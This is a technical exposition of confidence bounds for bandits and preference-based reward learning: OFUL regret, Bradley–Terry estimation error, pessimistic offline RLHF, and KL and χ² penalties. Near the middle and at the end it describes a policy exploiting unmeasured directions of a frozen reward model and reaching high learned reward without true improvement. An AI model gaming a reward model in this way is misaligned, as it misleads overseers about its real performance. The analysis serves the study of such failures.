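Since βₙ contributes another factor of about √d, the regret is of order d√n up to logarithms. Dani, Hayes and Kakade showed in 2008 that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. The bound holds whenever the confidence sets all contain θ*, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem in the 2011 paper has L inside the logarithms where the derivation gives L², which makes no difference if L = 1.

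The regret bound's actual values are less impressive than its rate. In the ten-feature example with R = 0.5, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the radius after 10,000 rounds is at most 5.3 and the regret bound is about 12,500, or 1.25 per round. The largest possible loss in a round is 2. After a million rounds, the bound falls to about 0.20 per round.

The rate improves if the best action beats every other by at least Δ. Each round's loss is then either zero or at least Δ, so it is at most rₜ²/Δ. The lemma applies without the Cauchy–Schwarz step, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues obtain a regret of order (log² n + d log n + d² log log n)/Δ. The condition is realistic for a short list of candidate responses, but it is less so when two of them are nearly equal.

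The variant of OFUL that seldom recomputes its estimate can wait until det V has doubled. Between updates, no norm can shrink by more than a factor of √2, so the regret bound is only about √2 times as large as it would be with an update every round. In the ten-feature example, the determinant can double at most 99 times in 10,000 rounds.

A learner that uses posterior sampling draws a weight vector from its current posterior and picks the best action for that draw, instead of choosing optimistically. Russo and Van Roy (2013) observe in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* that, given the history, the sampled action and the truly best action have the same distribution, so any upper limit computed from the history has the same expected value at both. The expected loss therefore splits up as it does for an optimistic learner, and the lemma again bounds the sum of the widths. The analyst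 can use the tightest valid limits available, and the algorithm never has to compute them. However, the guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so the prior has to be right.

### What a small λ changes

Gales and colleagues found an error in the 2011 regret proof. The proof replaces min(β√u, 1) with β·min(√u, 1), which is valid only if β is at least 1. The error has no effect when λ ≥ L², because truncating √u at 1 then changes nothing. It matters to users who choose a small λ to remove the √λ·S term from the radius.

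Their counterexample has no noise and d actions, one along each axis, and only the last has a nonzero reward, S. OFUL may try all the others first, for a total regret of (d − 1)S. Since R = 0, a bound of order dR√n would imply zero regret. The corrected bound is of order dR√n + dS up to logarithms. Its proof applies the lemma to rounds with squared norm at most 1 and bounds the regret in each remaining round by 2S. The count version of the lemma limits the number of those remaining rounds. The extra term is unavoidable because, on some problems of this kind, any algorithm makes about d bad choices before it finds the good one.

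Because the count depends on λ only through a logarithm, Gales and colleagues can shrink λ as the run goes on, so they don't need to guess S. They replace √λ·S in the radius with R√d and set λ to R²d/tᵅ in round t, for some fixed α. The confidence set becomes valid once √λ·S has fallen below R√d, which happens at round S^(2/α), where S is now the true length of θ*. With α = 2 and a true length of 30, that is round 30. The regret keeps its leading order, whereas OFUL could fail badly in their experiments when S was set too low. But the user doesn't know the true length, so can't tell when the intervals become valid. This is tolerable for regret, because a few bad early rounds add little to the total, but not for someone who needs to rely on an interval now.

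### Inputs that never enter the data

The lemma holds for any sequence of vectors of bounded length, even one chosen by an adversary. It does not involve rewards, so it would hold even if the grades were random numbers. Falling norms are therefore no evidence that a reward model is right. Assumptions about noise and realizability enter only through the radius, which we multiply by the norm to bound the error.

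Even a large dataset can leave some widths large, and assuming otherwise is a more common misreading. The lemma bounds the norms only at inputs that the learner then adds to the data. Take ten features with λ = 1, and suppose that all 10,000 observations equal the unit vector along the first axis. The determinant is then 10,001, so the squared norms sum to at most 2 log 10,001, or about 18, and their actual sum is 9.8. The norm along the first axis has fallen to 0.01, but it is still 1 along each of the other nine. With the earlier values of R, S and δ, the radius is 2.95, so the width is 0.03 along the first axis and 2.95 along each of the others.

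OFUL would switch to another axis if that axis had a higher upper limit. It would then receive a grade and add the input to V, and this feedback makes the lemma useful for bounding regret. A policy trained against a frozen reward model gets no such feedback. It can produce outputs along an unobserved axis a million times without a judge grading any of them, so the width there never changes.

### Information gain for kernels

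A bound containing d is useless when the feature vector is infinitely long, as it is for many kernels. The log-determinant in the middle of the lemma is still finite, because

log(det Vₙ / λᵈ) = log det(I + K/λ),

where K is the n × n matrix of inner products between the observed feature vectors. The right-hand side requires only the kernel, which supplies these inner products directly. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) proves the lemma in this form, measuring each norm after its own observation has entered V. The squared norm is then u/(1 + u), which is at most log(1 + u), so neither the truncation nor the factor of 2 is needed.

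*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) defines the maximum information gain γₙ as the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/λ) over all choices of n inputs, with λ equal to the noise variance. If the reward function is drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel, ½ log det(I + K/λ) is the mutual information between the function and its noisy observations. For linear rewards, γₙ is of order d log n. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, it is of order (log n)ᵈ⁺¹, where d is now the number of input coordinates. For the rougher functions of the Matérn family, the known bounds grow as a power of n.

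How γₙ enters the regret depends on what the user assumes about the reward. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) gives regret bounds for the standard optimistic algorithm of order √(nγₙ) if the reward is a draw from the known Gaussian process, and γₙ√n if it is any fixed function of bounded norm. The second bound is larger because the radius contains √γₙ, as in the kernel radius in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021). The second bound guarantees vanishing regret per round only if γₙ grows more slowly than √n. Even a good rate can be useless at realistic sizes, since with ten input coordinates and n = 10,000, a rate of (log n)¹¹ is about 40 billion. A user is better off computing the log-determinant of the observed inputs.

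### The eluder dimension for general classes

The squared norm is also the largest value, over all nonzero vectors w, of ⟨w, x⟩² divided by λ‖w‖² + Σ⟨w, xₛ⟩². If w is the difference between two candidate weight vectors, this value measures how much their reward functions can disagree at x when they nearly agree on the data. This interpretation does not depend on linearity.

Russo and Van Roy's eluder dimension applies the same idea to any class of functions. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) calls an input ε-dependent on earlier inputs if any two functions in the class that differ by at most ε on the earlier inputs (measured by the square root of the summed squared differences) also differ by at most ε on the new one. Otherwise the input is ε-independent, and the earlier inputs may not predict its reward. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which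 every input is ε′-independent of those before it, for a single ε′ ≥ ε. It is at most of order d log(1/ε) for linear functions, and at most the number of functions minus one for a finite class.

A finite class can reach that maximum. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 responses has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, which gives 1,000 possible reward functions. Learning that one response has reward 0 leaves the others as uncertain as before, and the eluder dimension is 999. Predicting rewards is easy, since a model that always answers 0 is right about 99.9% of the responses, but finding the response with reward 1 takes about 500 attempts on average. A model can therefore have low average error on a test set even when the eluder dimension is very large.

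*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) finds that the eluder dimension is comparable to more traditional measures of dimension for several common classes. The eluder dimension replaces d only in the sum of widths, and the paper uses the Kolmogorov dimension for the overall size of the class. The closest analogue of the lemma is the squared eluder coefficient in *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026), which directly bounds the sum of squared widths for every sequence of actions and every sequence of pairs of functions from the class. Both eluder measures describe the worst possible sequence of inputs, whereas the log-determinant can be computed for the inputs actually observed. In the one-axis example, this lowers the bound from 138 to 18.

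## Replacing numerical rewards with comparisons

The confidence sets described so far assume numerical grades. When the labels are choices between two responses, the ellipsoid from the linear case still works, but it can be much larger.

### From grades to choices

Suppose a judge sees a prompt with two responses, whose feature vectors are φ₁ and φ₀. Let y be 1 if the judge prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, the probability that y = 1 is σ(⟨θ*, x⟩), where x = φ₁ − φ₀. The difference x therefore replaces the feature vector of a single response, and the design matrix is the sum of xxᵀ over comparisons. If judges only compare responses of equal length, the data contain no information about how length affects the reward.

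Least squares no longer fits, because a choice isn't a reward plus noise. Maximum likelihood instead picks the θ that minimises the average loss

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩))].

This is logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept. It has no closed-form solution, but the loss is convex, so standard software finds the minimum.

### Lemma 3.1 and its proof

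Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the error of this estimate θ̂. Let L be an upper limit on the length of any feature vector and B an upper limit on the length of θ*, and restrict θ̂ to the same length. Let Σ be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the n comparisons. Then, for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where C is an unspecified constant and γ, the curvature factor, is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. Since Σ is an average, n(Σ + λI) corresponds to the earlier design matrix V with regularisation nλ. Multiplying the right-hand side by √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x) bounds the error in the reward difference at x.

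The proof has four steps. Write Δ for θ̂ − θ* and ‖Δ‖ for the left-hand side above.

1. The second derivative of the loss is (1/n) Σ σ′(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)xᵢxᵢᵀ, where σ′(z) = 1/(2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) is the slope of σ. Every slope is at least γ, so moving from θ* to θ̂ raises the loss by at least ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩ + (γ/2)ΔᵀΣΔ. (The paper omits the ½, which affects only C.)
2. Since θ̂ minimises the loss, the move can't raise it. Therefore (γ/2)ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ −⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the right-hand side is at most ‖Δ‖ times the length of the gradient, measured in the norm given by (Σ + λI)⁻¹.
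3. The gradient at θ* is −(1/n) Σ ηᵢxᵢ, where ηᵢ = yᵢ − σ(⟨θ*, xᵢ⟩) has mean zero. Apart from the sign and the factor 1/n, this is the accumulated noise from the linear case. Its squared length is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Both weight vectors have length at most B, so the regulariser adds at most 4λB² to ΔᵀΣΔ. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality for ‖Δ‖ gives the lemma.

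Step 3 treats the comparisons as fixed and the choices as independent. The lemma therefore holds for all inputs at once when the comparisons come from a single batch, but it does not cover comparisons selected after seeing earlier choices.

### The size of the curvature factor

The lemma as printed sets γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), which is valid only if no two rewards differ by more than LB. But LB limits the size of a single reward, so two responses with rewards LB and −LB can differ by 2LB. The proof in the paper's appendix does use 2LB, as do the theorems on nonlinear rewards and on rankings split into pairs. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows a feature difference to be twice as long as a feature vector. The proof therefore supports the lemma only with 2LB in place of LB, unless L is redefined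 to limit the length of feature differences.

The table shows how much this matters. Its widths assume ten features, 10,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0, and use a standard explicit tail bound in step 3 instead of the unknown C. They are calculated for a difference x with xᵀΣ⁻¹x = 10, the average over the compared pairs.

| Largest reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | Radius factor, 1/γ | Data factor, 1/γ² | Width | Largest possible error |
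| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million | 3,600 | 20 |

With LB = 1, the printed formula gives a radius about 5 times as large as in a linear model with the same noise, so reaching a given radius takes about 26 times as much data. With LB = 5, the factors are about 150 and 22,600. If the range is read as 2LB, the rows for 2 and 10 apply to these two cases instead. A factor of 4 in the radius is only a change of units, since a reward difference of 1 changes the preference probability by at most 0.25. The rest of the increase is a real penalty. In the last two rows, the bound is useless because its width exceeds any error that the assumptions allow.

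### Why near-certain choices carry little information

If judges prefer one response with probability p, the Fisher information about the reward difference from a single comparison is p(1 − p), which equals the slope of σ at that difference. It is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0066 for a pair whose rewards differ by 5. After 1,000 comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.06 for the even pair and 0.39 for the other, where the estimate depends on the roughly seven comparisons in which judges prefer the lower-reward response.

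If all 1,000 judges choose the same response, the result rules out a difference below 5.8 at 95% confidence but sets no upper limit. A difference of 7 would produce unanimity 40% of the time, and a difference of 100 almost always would. The likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that the same can happen with many features, even when the comparisons cover every direction. It happens if some weight vector contradicts none of the judges' choices and scores the chosen response strictly higher in at least one pair. Restricting θ̂ to length at most B keeps it finite, but its size in the direction of that vector then depends on B.

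Li and Xu prove that, without a limit on the range, every estimator has infinite expected squared error in the worst case. They also prove that the unrestricted estimate exists and is unique with high probability once the number of comparisons exceeds a threshold. For evenly spread comparisons, the threshold is of order e³ᴹd^(3/2) up to logarithms, where M is the largest true difference among the compared pairs. The factor e³ᴹ is 3.3 million at M = 5, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so fewer comparisons may be enough.

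### Using the curvature at each comparison

The factor 1/γ is too pessimistic because it combines the noisiest choices, which occur when two options are evenly matched, with the smallest slope, which occurs when one option is strongly preferred. These never occur in the same comparison. In the logistic model, the variance of a choice equals the slope s at the same point, so the average of n choices on one pair has standard deviation √(s/n). Dividing by the slope to convert this into a reward difference gives 1/√(sn). The penalty is therefore a factor of 12 instead of 150 at a difference of 5, and 148 instead of 22,000 at a difference of 10.

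With the correct range of 2LB, 1/√γ equals e^(LB) + e^(−LB), which is slightly less than the 1/γ printed in Lemma 3.1. The printed formula should therefore hold in large samples, up to the constant, although the paper's proof doesn't establish it. Anyone who needs a proved bound for a finite sample should use 2LB.

Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, turned the argument about variance into a bound for adaptively collected data. They replace V with

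H(θ) = λI + Σ σ′(⟨θ, xₛ⟩)xₛxₛᵀ,

which weights each observation by its slope. The sub-Gaussian condition in the linear proof treats all labels as equally noisy, while their inequality uses the variance of each one. Measured in the norm given by the inverse of H(θ*), the accumulated noise is then of order √(d log T) over T rounds for a suitable λ, without any factor of 1/γ. Because the weights depend on θ, the resulting confidence set is not an ellipsoid.

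Ignoring d and logarithmic factors, earlier regret bounds for logistic bandits grew like √T/γ. Faury and colleagues first reduce this to √(T/γ), as Filippi and colleagues had conjectured in 2010, and then to √T + 1/γ. When an advertisement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a click, 1/γ is about 1,000, so the final bound removes a factor of about 1,000 from the √T term.

These results bound errors in probabilities, which is easier than bounding errors in rewards. If a reward difference is 5, give or take 2, the preference probability still lies between 95% and 99.9%. This uncertainty hardly matters to a learner whose regret is measured in lost clicks, but it can matter a great deal in RLHF, where the policy usually maximises the raw score and a gain of 7 counts for more than twice as much as a gain of 3. The factor 1/√s in the reward error is unavoidable, since the Cramér–Rao inequality gives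 the same limit for any unbiased estimator.

### Confidence sets from the likelihood

A simpler set includes every θ whose total loss, the sum over comparisons, is close to the minimum. Abeille and colleagues used this form in 2021, and *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) still relies on their version. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, found a smaller radius with explicit constants. Scale the features so that no difference is longer than 1, and let M = 2LB be the resulting limit on the length of θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times, the total loss at θ* exceeds the minimum by at most

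β² = log(1/δ) + d log(max(e, 2eMG/d)),

where G limits how fast the total loss can change with θ. For binary choices, G = (1 + M/2)n is large enough.

The proof again involves a gambler. For any fixed θ, we divide the probability it assigns to the observed choices by the probability that θ* assigns to them. This ratio is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds. If the gambler spreads the initial stake evenly over all allowed weight vectors, then by Ville's inequality the average wealth stays below 1/δ forever, with probability at least 1 − δ. Shrinking the allowed set towards θ̂ by a factor c leaves a fraction cᵈ of its volume, and the total loss within this smaller set exceeds the minimum by at most 2McG. If θ* had a much higher loss than θ̂, the smaller set alone would push the average wealth above 1/δ. Setting c = d/(2MG) gives the formula.

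The proof does not use a lower bound on the slope. With ten features, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, raising M from 2 to 10 increases β² only from about 103 to 130. But the gambler's odds must be fair, so the choice probabilities must follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which may not hold for a mixed population of judges.

To get widths from a formula, Lee and colleagues enclose the set in an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the second derivative of the loss at θ̂. Its squared radius is 2(1 + M)β² when λ = 0. In the example with M = 10, if the estimated differences among the compared pairs are all near zero, the width at an average pair is about 3.4, compared with 3,600 from Lemma 3.1. If the differences are all near 10, the width is about 250, which is still too large to be useful. Using local curvature thus limits the exponential penalty to directions in which the comparisons actually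 were lopsided. Avoiding the penalty in those directions depends on which pairs someone chooses to compare.

*Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023), an earlier paper by the same authors, gave a confidence set whose squared radius had M multiplying log(1/δ). The 2024 paper removes that factor and tests the new set in simulated logistic bandits with two features and 10,000 rounds. An optimistic algorithm using the new set with its published constants had some of the lowest regret among the methods compared. The algorithm had higher regret when it used the ellipsoid instead.

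For a single batch and one input fixed in advance, a narrower interval is available. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, prove that the error at x is at most

5.2 √(xᵀH(θ̂)⁻¹x) · √(log(2(2 + m)/δ)),

where m is the number of distinct feature differences in the data and H has no regulariser. Neither d nor M appears, and the width in the near-even example is about 1.2. But the bound requires that no single comparison have too much influence: xₛᵀH(θ*)⁻¹xₛ must be at most 1/(d + log(6(2 + m)/δ)) for every compared pair. Because slopes never exceed 0.25, the average of these quantities is at least 4d/n, so n has to be at least about 4d². With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that is 67 million comparisons. Li and Xu also need a number of order d² to prove that the unrestricted estimate reaches the best possible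 error rate along the compared differences, because of a bias that is negligible only in larger samples.

More recent work extends the approach. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) covers logistic bandits with infinitely many features, and an exponential factor appears only in a second-order term of the regret. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) builds a tight confidence set around an estimator that processes each observation only once.

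These papers define κ differently, so comparing their rates requires some care. Faury and colleagues use κ for the inverse of the smallest slope, while Jun and colleagues use it for the slope itself. The 2023 paper defines three versions of the inverse: one takes the worst case over all allowed weights, one uses the true weights, and one averages the slope over the best actions. The first can be exponentially larger than the last.

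### Only differences can be identified

Because comparisons leave the absolute level of a reward undetermined, all these bounds concern reward differences. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the first feature always cancels and

Σ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]].

For the single response (1, 1), the norm √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x) is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and about 100 at λ = 0.0001. Lowering λ also shrinks the radius in Lemma 3.1, but the radius is always at least C√λ·B and the norm is always at least 1/√λ. The width for the single score is the product of the two, so it is at least CB for any λ and any number of comparisons, and mostly reflects the assumption about the length of θ*.

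The remedy is to subtract a reference vector v before computing the width. With v = (1, 0), the first response becomes (0, 1) and its norm is below 1. The bound then applies to how much better the first response is than the second, which can be estimated from the comparisons. Subtracting the same vector from every feature vector doesn't change which response ranks first. The pessimistic policy rule in the same paper includes this step, and the paper suggests using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

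With many prompts, a single typical vector v may not be enough. Judges usually compare responses to the same prompt, so any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels. A reward model can therefore be accurate within every prompt even if its scores for different prompts can't be compared. For a policy's average reward, a suitable v is the average feature vector of a reference policy's responses to the same prompts, because the prompt-only features cancel again.

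The paper also assumes that the weights in θ* sum to zero, to make θ* identifiable. This is harmless if every response has its own weight, because it only fixes the reward level, which comparisons leave undetermined. In the two-response example, it sets the reward of the response (1, 1) to zero. With general features, it can even exclude the true reward differences, so it isn't a safe default. Numerical ratings could instead fix the level from data. Zeng and colleagues combine ratings and comparisons in one confidence set, assuming that both depend on the same θ*.

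Shared features can also help determine reward differences between responses that no chain of comparisons connects. In an example from Li and Xu, judges compare a response with features (0, 0) to one with (1, 1), and a response with (0, 1) to one with (1, 0), but never compare responses across the two pairs. The two feature differences still span the plane, so the data determine both weights and hence all the reward differences. This inference depends entirely on the reward being linear in the features.

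Without shared features, the comparisons must form a connected network. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds each pair's error by a term specific to that pair plus a term for the whole network. The pair's term depends on the effective resistance between its two items, calculated by treating every comparison as a unit resistor. If judges compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, the resistance between A and C is 0.02, twice that between A and B. Effective resistance equals the squared norm of the feature difference under the (generalised) inverse of the unregularised design matrix, so it plays the same role as that norm does in the linear case.

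### Rankings of more than two outputs

Some developers ask judges to rank K responses to a prompt. The usual assumption is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge ranks a response first with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then chooses second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

A developer can maximise the likelihood of the full rankings or, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat the pairs as ordinary comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge. Their bound for full rankings has an extra factor of K² in the radius and a smaller γ, e^(−4LB). Their bound for split rankings is the same as for ordinary comparisons, with a range of 2LB and Σ averaged over all the pairs. They attribute the apparent advantage of splitting to a loose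 analysis, because the estimate from full rankings has the smaller variance in large samples.

In the bound for split rankings, n is the number of rankings. The pairs from one ranking come from the same judgement, so they are not independent. With K = 4, counting each of the six pairs as a separate comparison makes the radius up to √6 (about 2.4) times smaller than the theorem supports.

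## Using the bound on a fixed preference dataset

The elliptical potential lemma limits the confidence widths only at inputs that enter the data. Judges never label the responses of a policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons, so guarantees for fixed data replace the lemma with a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the dataset covers a given policy's outputs.

For linear rewards, let x_π be the average feature vector of policy π's responses across prompts, minus a reference vector v, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, as in Lemma 3.1. The coverage coefficient of π is √(x_πᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x_π). Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions does not change this coefficient, so the error bound falls only because the radius shrinks like 1/√n. If a fraction q of the comparisons lie along some direction and the rest are perpendicular to it, the coefficient of a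 unit vector in that direction is about 1/√q.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues starts from the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ and the confidence set around it, whose radius β is the right-hand side of Lemma 3.1. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any weight vector in the set gives it,

Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, x_π⟩ − β√(x_πᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x_π),

and returns the policy with the highest score.

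Suppose judges have compared two responses to the same prompt with a reference response, A 400 times and B 4 times. The two feature differences are perpendicular and have length 1, v is the reference response's feature vector, and λ is negligible. If the radius is 2 in the norm given by the design matrix V = nΣ, the width is 2/√400 = 0.1 for A and 2/√4 = 1 for B.

| Response | Comparisons | Estimated score | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
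| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 400 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The greedy rule, which trusts the estimates, picks B, while the pessimistic rule picks A.

Pessimism guarantees a higher reward here by picking A, but it has a larger worst-case regret. The confidence set allows B to be anywhere from 0.6 worse than A to 1.4 better, so the worst-case regret is 1.4 for picking A and 0.6 for picking B. With only these two candidates, B is a reasonable gamble. Picking the candidate with the highest estimate becomes riskier as the number of candidates like B grows, because the highest of 1,000 poorly supported estimates is likely to be an overestimate.

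Theorem 3.2 bounds the shortfall of the pessimistic policy π̂ against the best policy π*. Write J(π) = ⟨θ*, x_π⟩ for the true value, and split the shortfall into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. If the confidence set contains θ*, the third bracket is also at most zero, since Ĵ is the lowest value over the set. In the first bracket, θ* and the minimising weight vector both lie within β of θ̂, so this bracket is at most 2β times the coverage coefficient of π*. The printed theorem omits the factor of 2, which changes the bound's numerical value but not its rate.

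This argument mirrors the one for OFUL. Pessimism removes the width at the chosen policy and leaves the width at the best one, so the bound is small only if the existing data have already made that width small. The proof also works with any other policy in place of π*, so π̂ can't be much worse than any policy that the data cover well. In the example, the theorem limits the loss to 0.2 if A is best and 2.0 if B is best.

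Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting v leaves the induced policy unchanged. This is true of the greedy policy, but the choice of v can change the pessimistic one. If v is B's feature vector, B has a score of exactly 0 and A has a lower bound of −1.4, so the pessimistic rule picks B. Because v acts as a default that the rule departs from only when the data show an improvement, it should represent a well-covered response or policy.

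### A problem where the plain estimate fails

Theorem 3.9 gives a problem with one prompt and four responses, whose features are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so the rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and the fourth response is best. Judges compare the first response with the second n − 1 times, which gives information only about the second weight. They compare the second response with the third once.

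That one comparison is the only evidence about the first weight. The judge prefers the second response with probability 27%, although its reward is lower by 1. When that happens, maximum likelihood normally makes the first weight positive, which puts the first response above the fourth and the second above the third. The greedy policy therefore picks one of the first two responses and loses at least 1 in reward.

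The paper concludes that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but its proof covers only n above 500 because it also requires a good estimate of the second weight. That requirement is unnecessary, because a positive first weight in θ̂ is enough to cause the mistake. The limit on the length of θ̂ can make this weight negative when nearly all the other judges prefer the first response, but a direct calculation shows that the chance of this is at most about 2%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

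A pessimistic policy avoids this error. With v = 0, the width at the second response stays large however many comparisons the first pair receives, while the width at the fourth response shrinks like 1/√n, so the policy's loss shrinks at that rate too. This advantage over the greedy policy depends on the neglected pair receiving only one comparison however large n becomes. If that pair received a fixed share of the comparisons, the greedy policy would eventually choose correctly too, though this could take a very long time if the share were small.

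Theorem 3.10 shows that no method can do much better than pessimism when coverage is the only guarantee. For any method, there is a problem with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ on which the method's loss is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n), if n is at least of order dΛ². The construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. One response is slightly better or slightly worse than another, but appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons. Each prompt then has about 6n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons, too few to detect a difference of order Λ√(d/n). The lower bound matches Theorem 3.2 in n, d and Λ, but not in the curvature factor, because all the rewards in the construction are small.

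### Coverage of a language-model policy

Papers on language models often define coverage by probabilities instead of features. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) uses C(π), the average of π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) over the responses a that π gives to prompts s, where π_ref is the reference policy that generated the compared responses. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in 1,000, C is 1,000. The feature-based coefficient can be much smaller because it also takes into account comparisons of other responses with similar features.

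*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives regret bounds for both greedy and pessimistic policies. The greedy bound depends on the coverage of every candidate policy, while the pessimistic bound depends only on the coverage of the best one. But the pessimistic rule subtracts an error level times √(C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the coverage of policy π, so a user must know the error level and each candidate's coverage to apply it.

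A reference policy can give every response some probability and still provide poor coverage. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that the comparisons may vary very little in some feature directions. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and responses are drawn independently, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected Σ is at most 2/d. A bound that treats this eigenvalue as a constant therefore hides a dependence on the dimension d.

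*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that limited coverage also constrains direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper's worst-case lower bound on the divergence between the target policy and one learned by any purely offline method is proportional to a coverage coefficient divided by n, up to a cap.

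### KL regularisation as indirect pessimism

Developers commonly use a KL penalty instead of confidence widths. They maximise the average learned reward minus τ times the KL divergence from π to π_ref, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's responses. The optimal policy is π_ref multiplied by exp(r̂/τ) and rescaled to sum to one. Zhu and colleagues see such penalties as a practical substitute for pessimism, because the penalties keep the policy near the responses the data cover.

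The substitute is imperfect because the penalty does not depend on how many comparisons support a score. Suppose the reference policy produces A 100 times as often as B, in line with the comparison counts above, and produces nothing else. With the estimated scores of 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, the optimised policy produces B 35% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 97% of the time at τ = 0.05. Replacing the estimates with their lower bounds reduces B's share at τ = 0.1 to below 0.01%. If the reference policy produced A and B equally often, the penalty alone would not favour A.

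In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) analyse the combination of lower confidence bounds and a KL penalty for numerical rewards between 0 and 1. For fixed numbers of prompts and responses, the shortfall on the penalised objective is of order C/(τn) under a strong penalty and √(C/n) under a weak one, where C is now the largest ratio of optimal to reference probability. They also show that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. They compare this with a greedy method by Wu and colleagues (2025), whose bound contains exp(1/τ) instead of C. A KL penalty limits the optimal policy's probability ratios to exp(1/τ), so it provides some coverage without pessimism, but at τ = 0.1 that limit is about 22,000.

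Pessimism is not always necessary. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains sharp guarantees from plain least squares in KL-regularised two-player games. But it assumes that the data cover what happens when either player alone departs from equilibrium, which is a stronger condition than covering the equilibrium itself.

A different penalty can measure coverage directly. If e is the error of the reward model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

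|average of e under π| ≤ √(C(π) × average of e² under π_ref).

C(π) therefore controls how well accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to π. It equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence as Huang and colleagues define it, so penalising that divergence penalises poor coverage. With this penalty and rewards between 0 and R, the optimal probability ratio is at most about 1 + R/τ, compared with exp(R/τ) under a KL penalty. At R/τ = 10, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

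Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, applies this idea with a one-line change to DPO that replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The shortfall against any chosen policy is of order √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage, but the bound also contains a factor e²ᴿ from the logistic model. Reaching this rate requires tuning τ to C, which is unknown. If τ is set without knowing C, the bound grows with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues also prove that coverage of a single policy is not enough under general preference models, where the judges' choices need not follow from a reward.

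### When a small KL divergence is not safe

A KL penalty can also fail when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no improvement in true reward.

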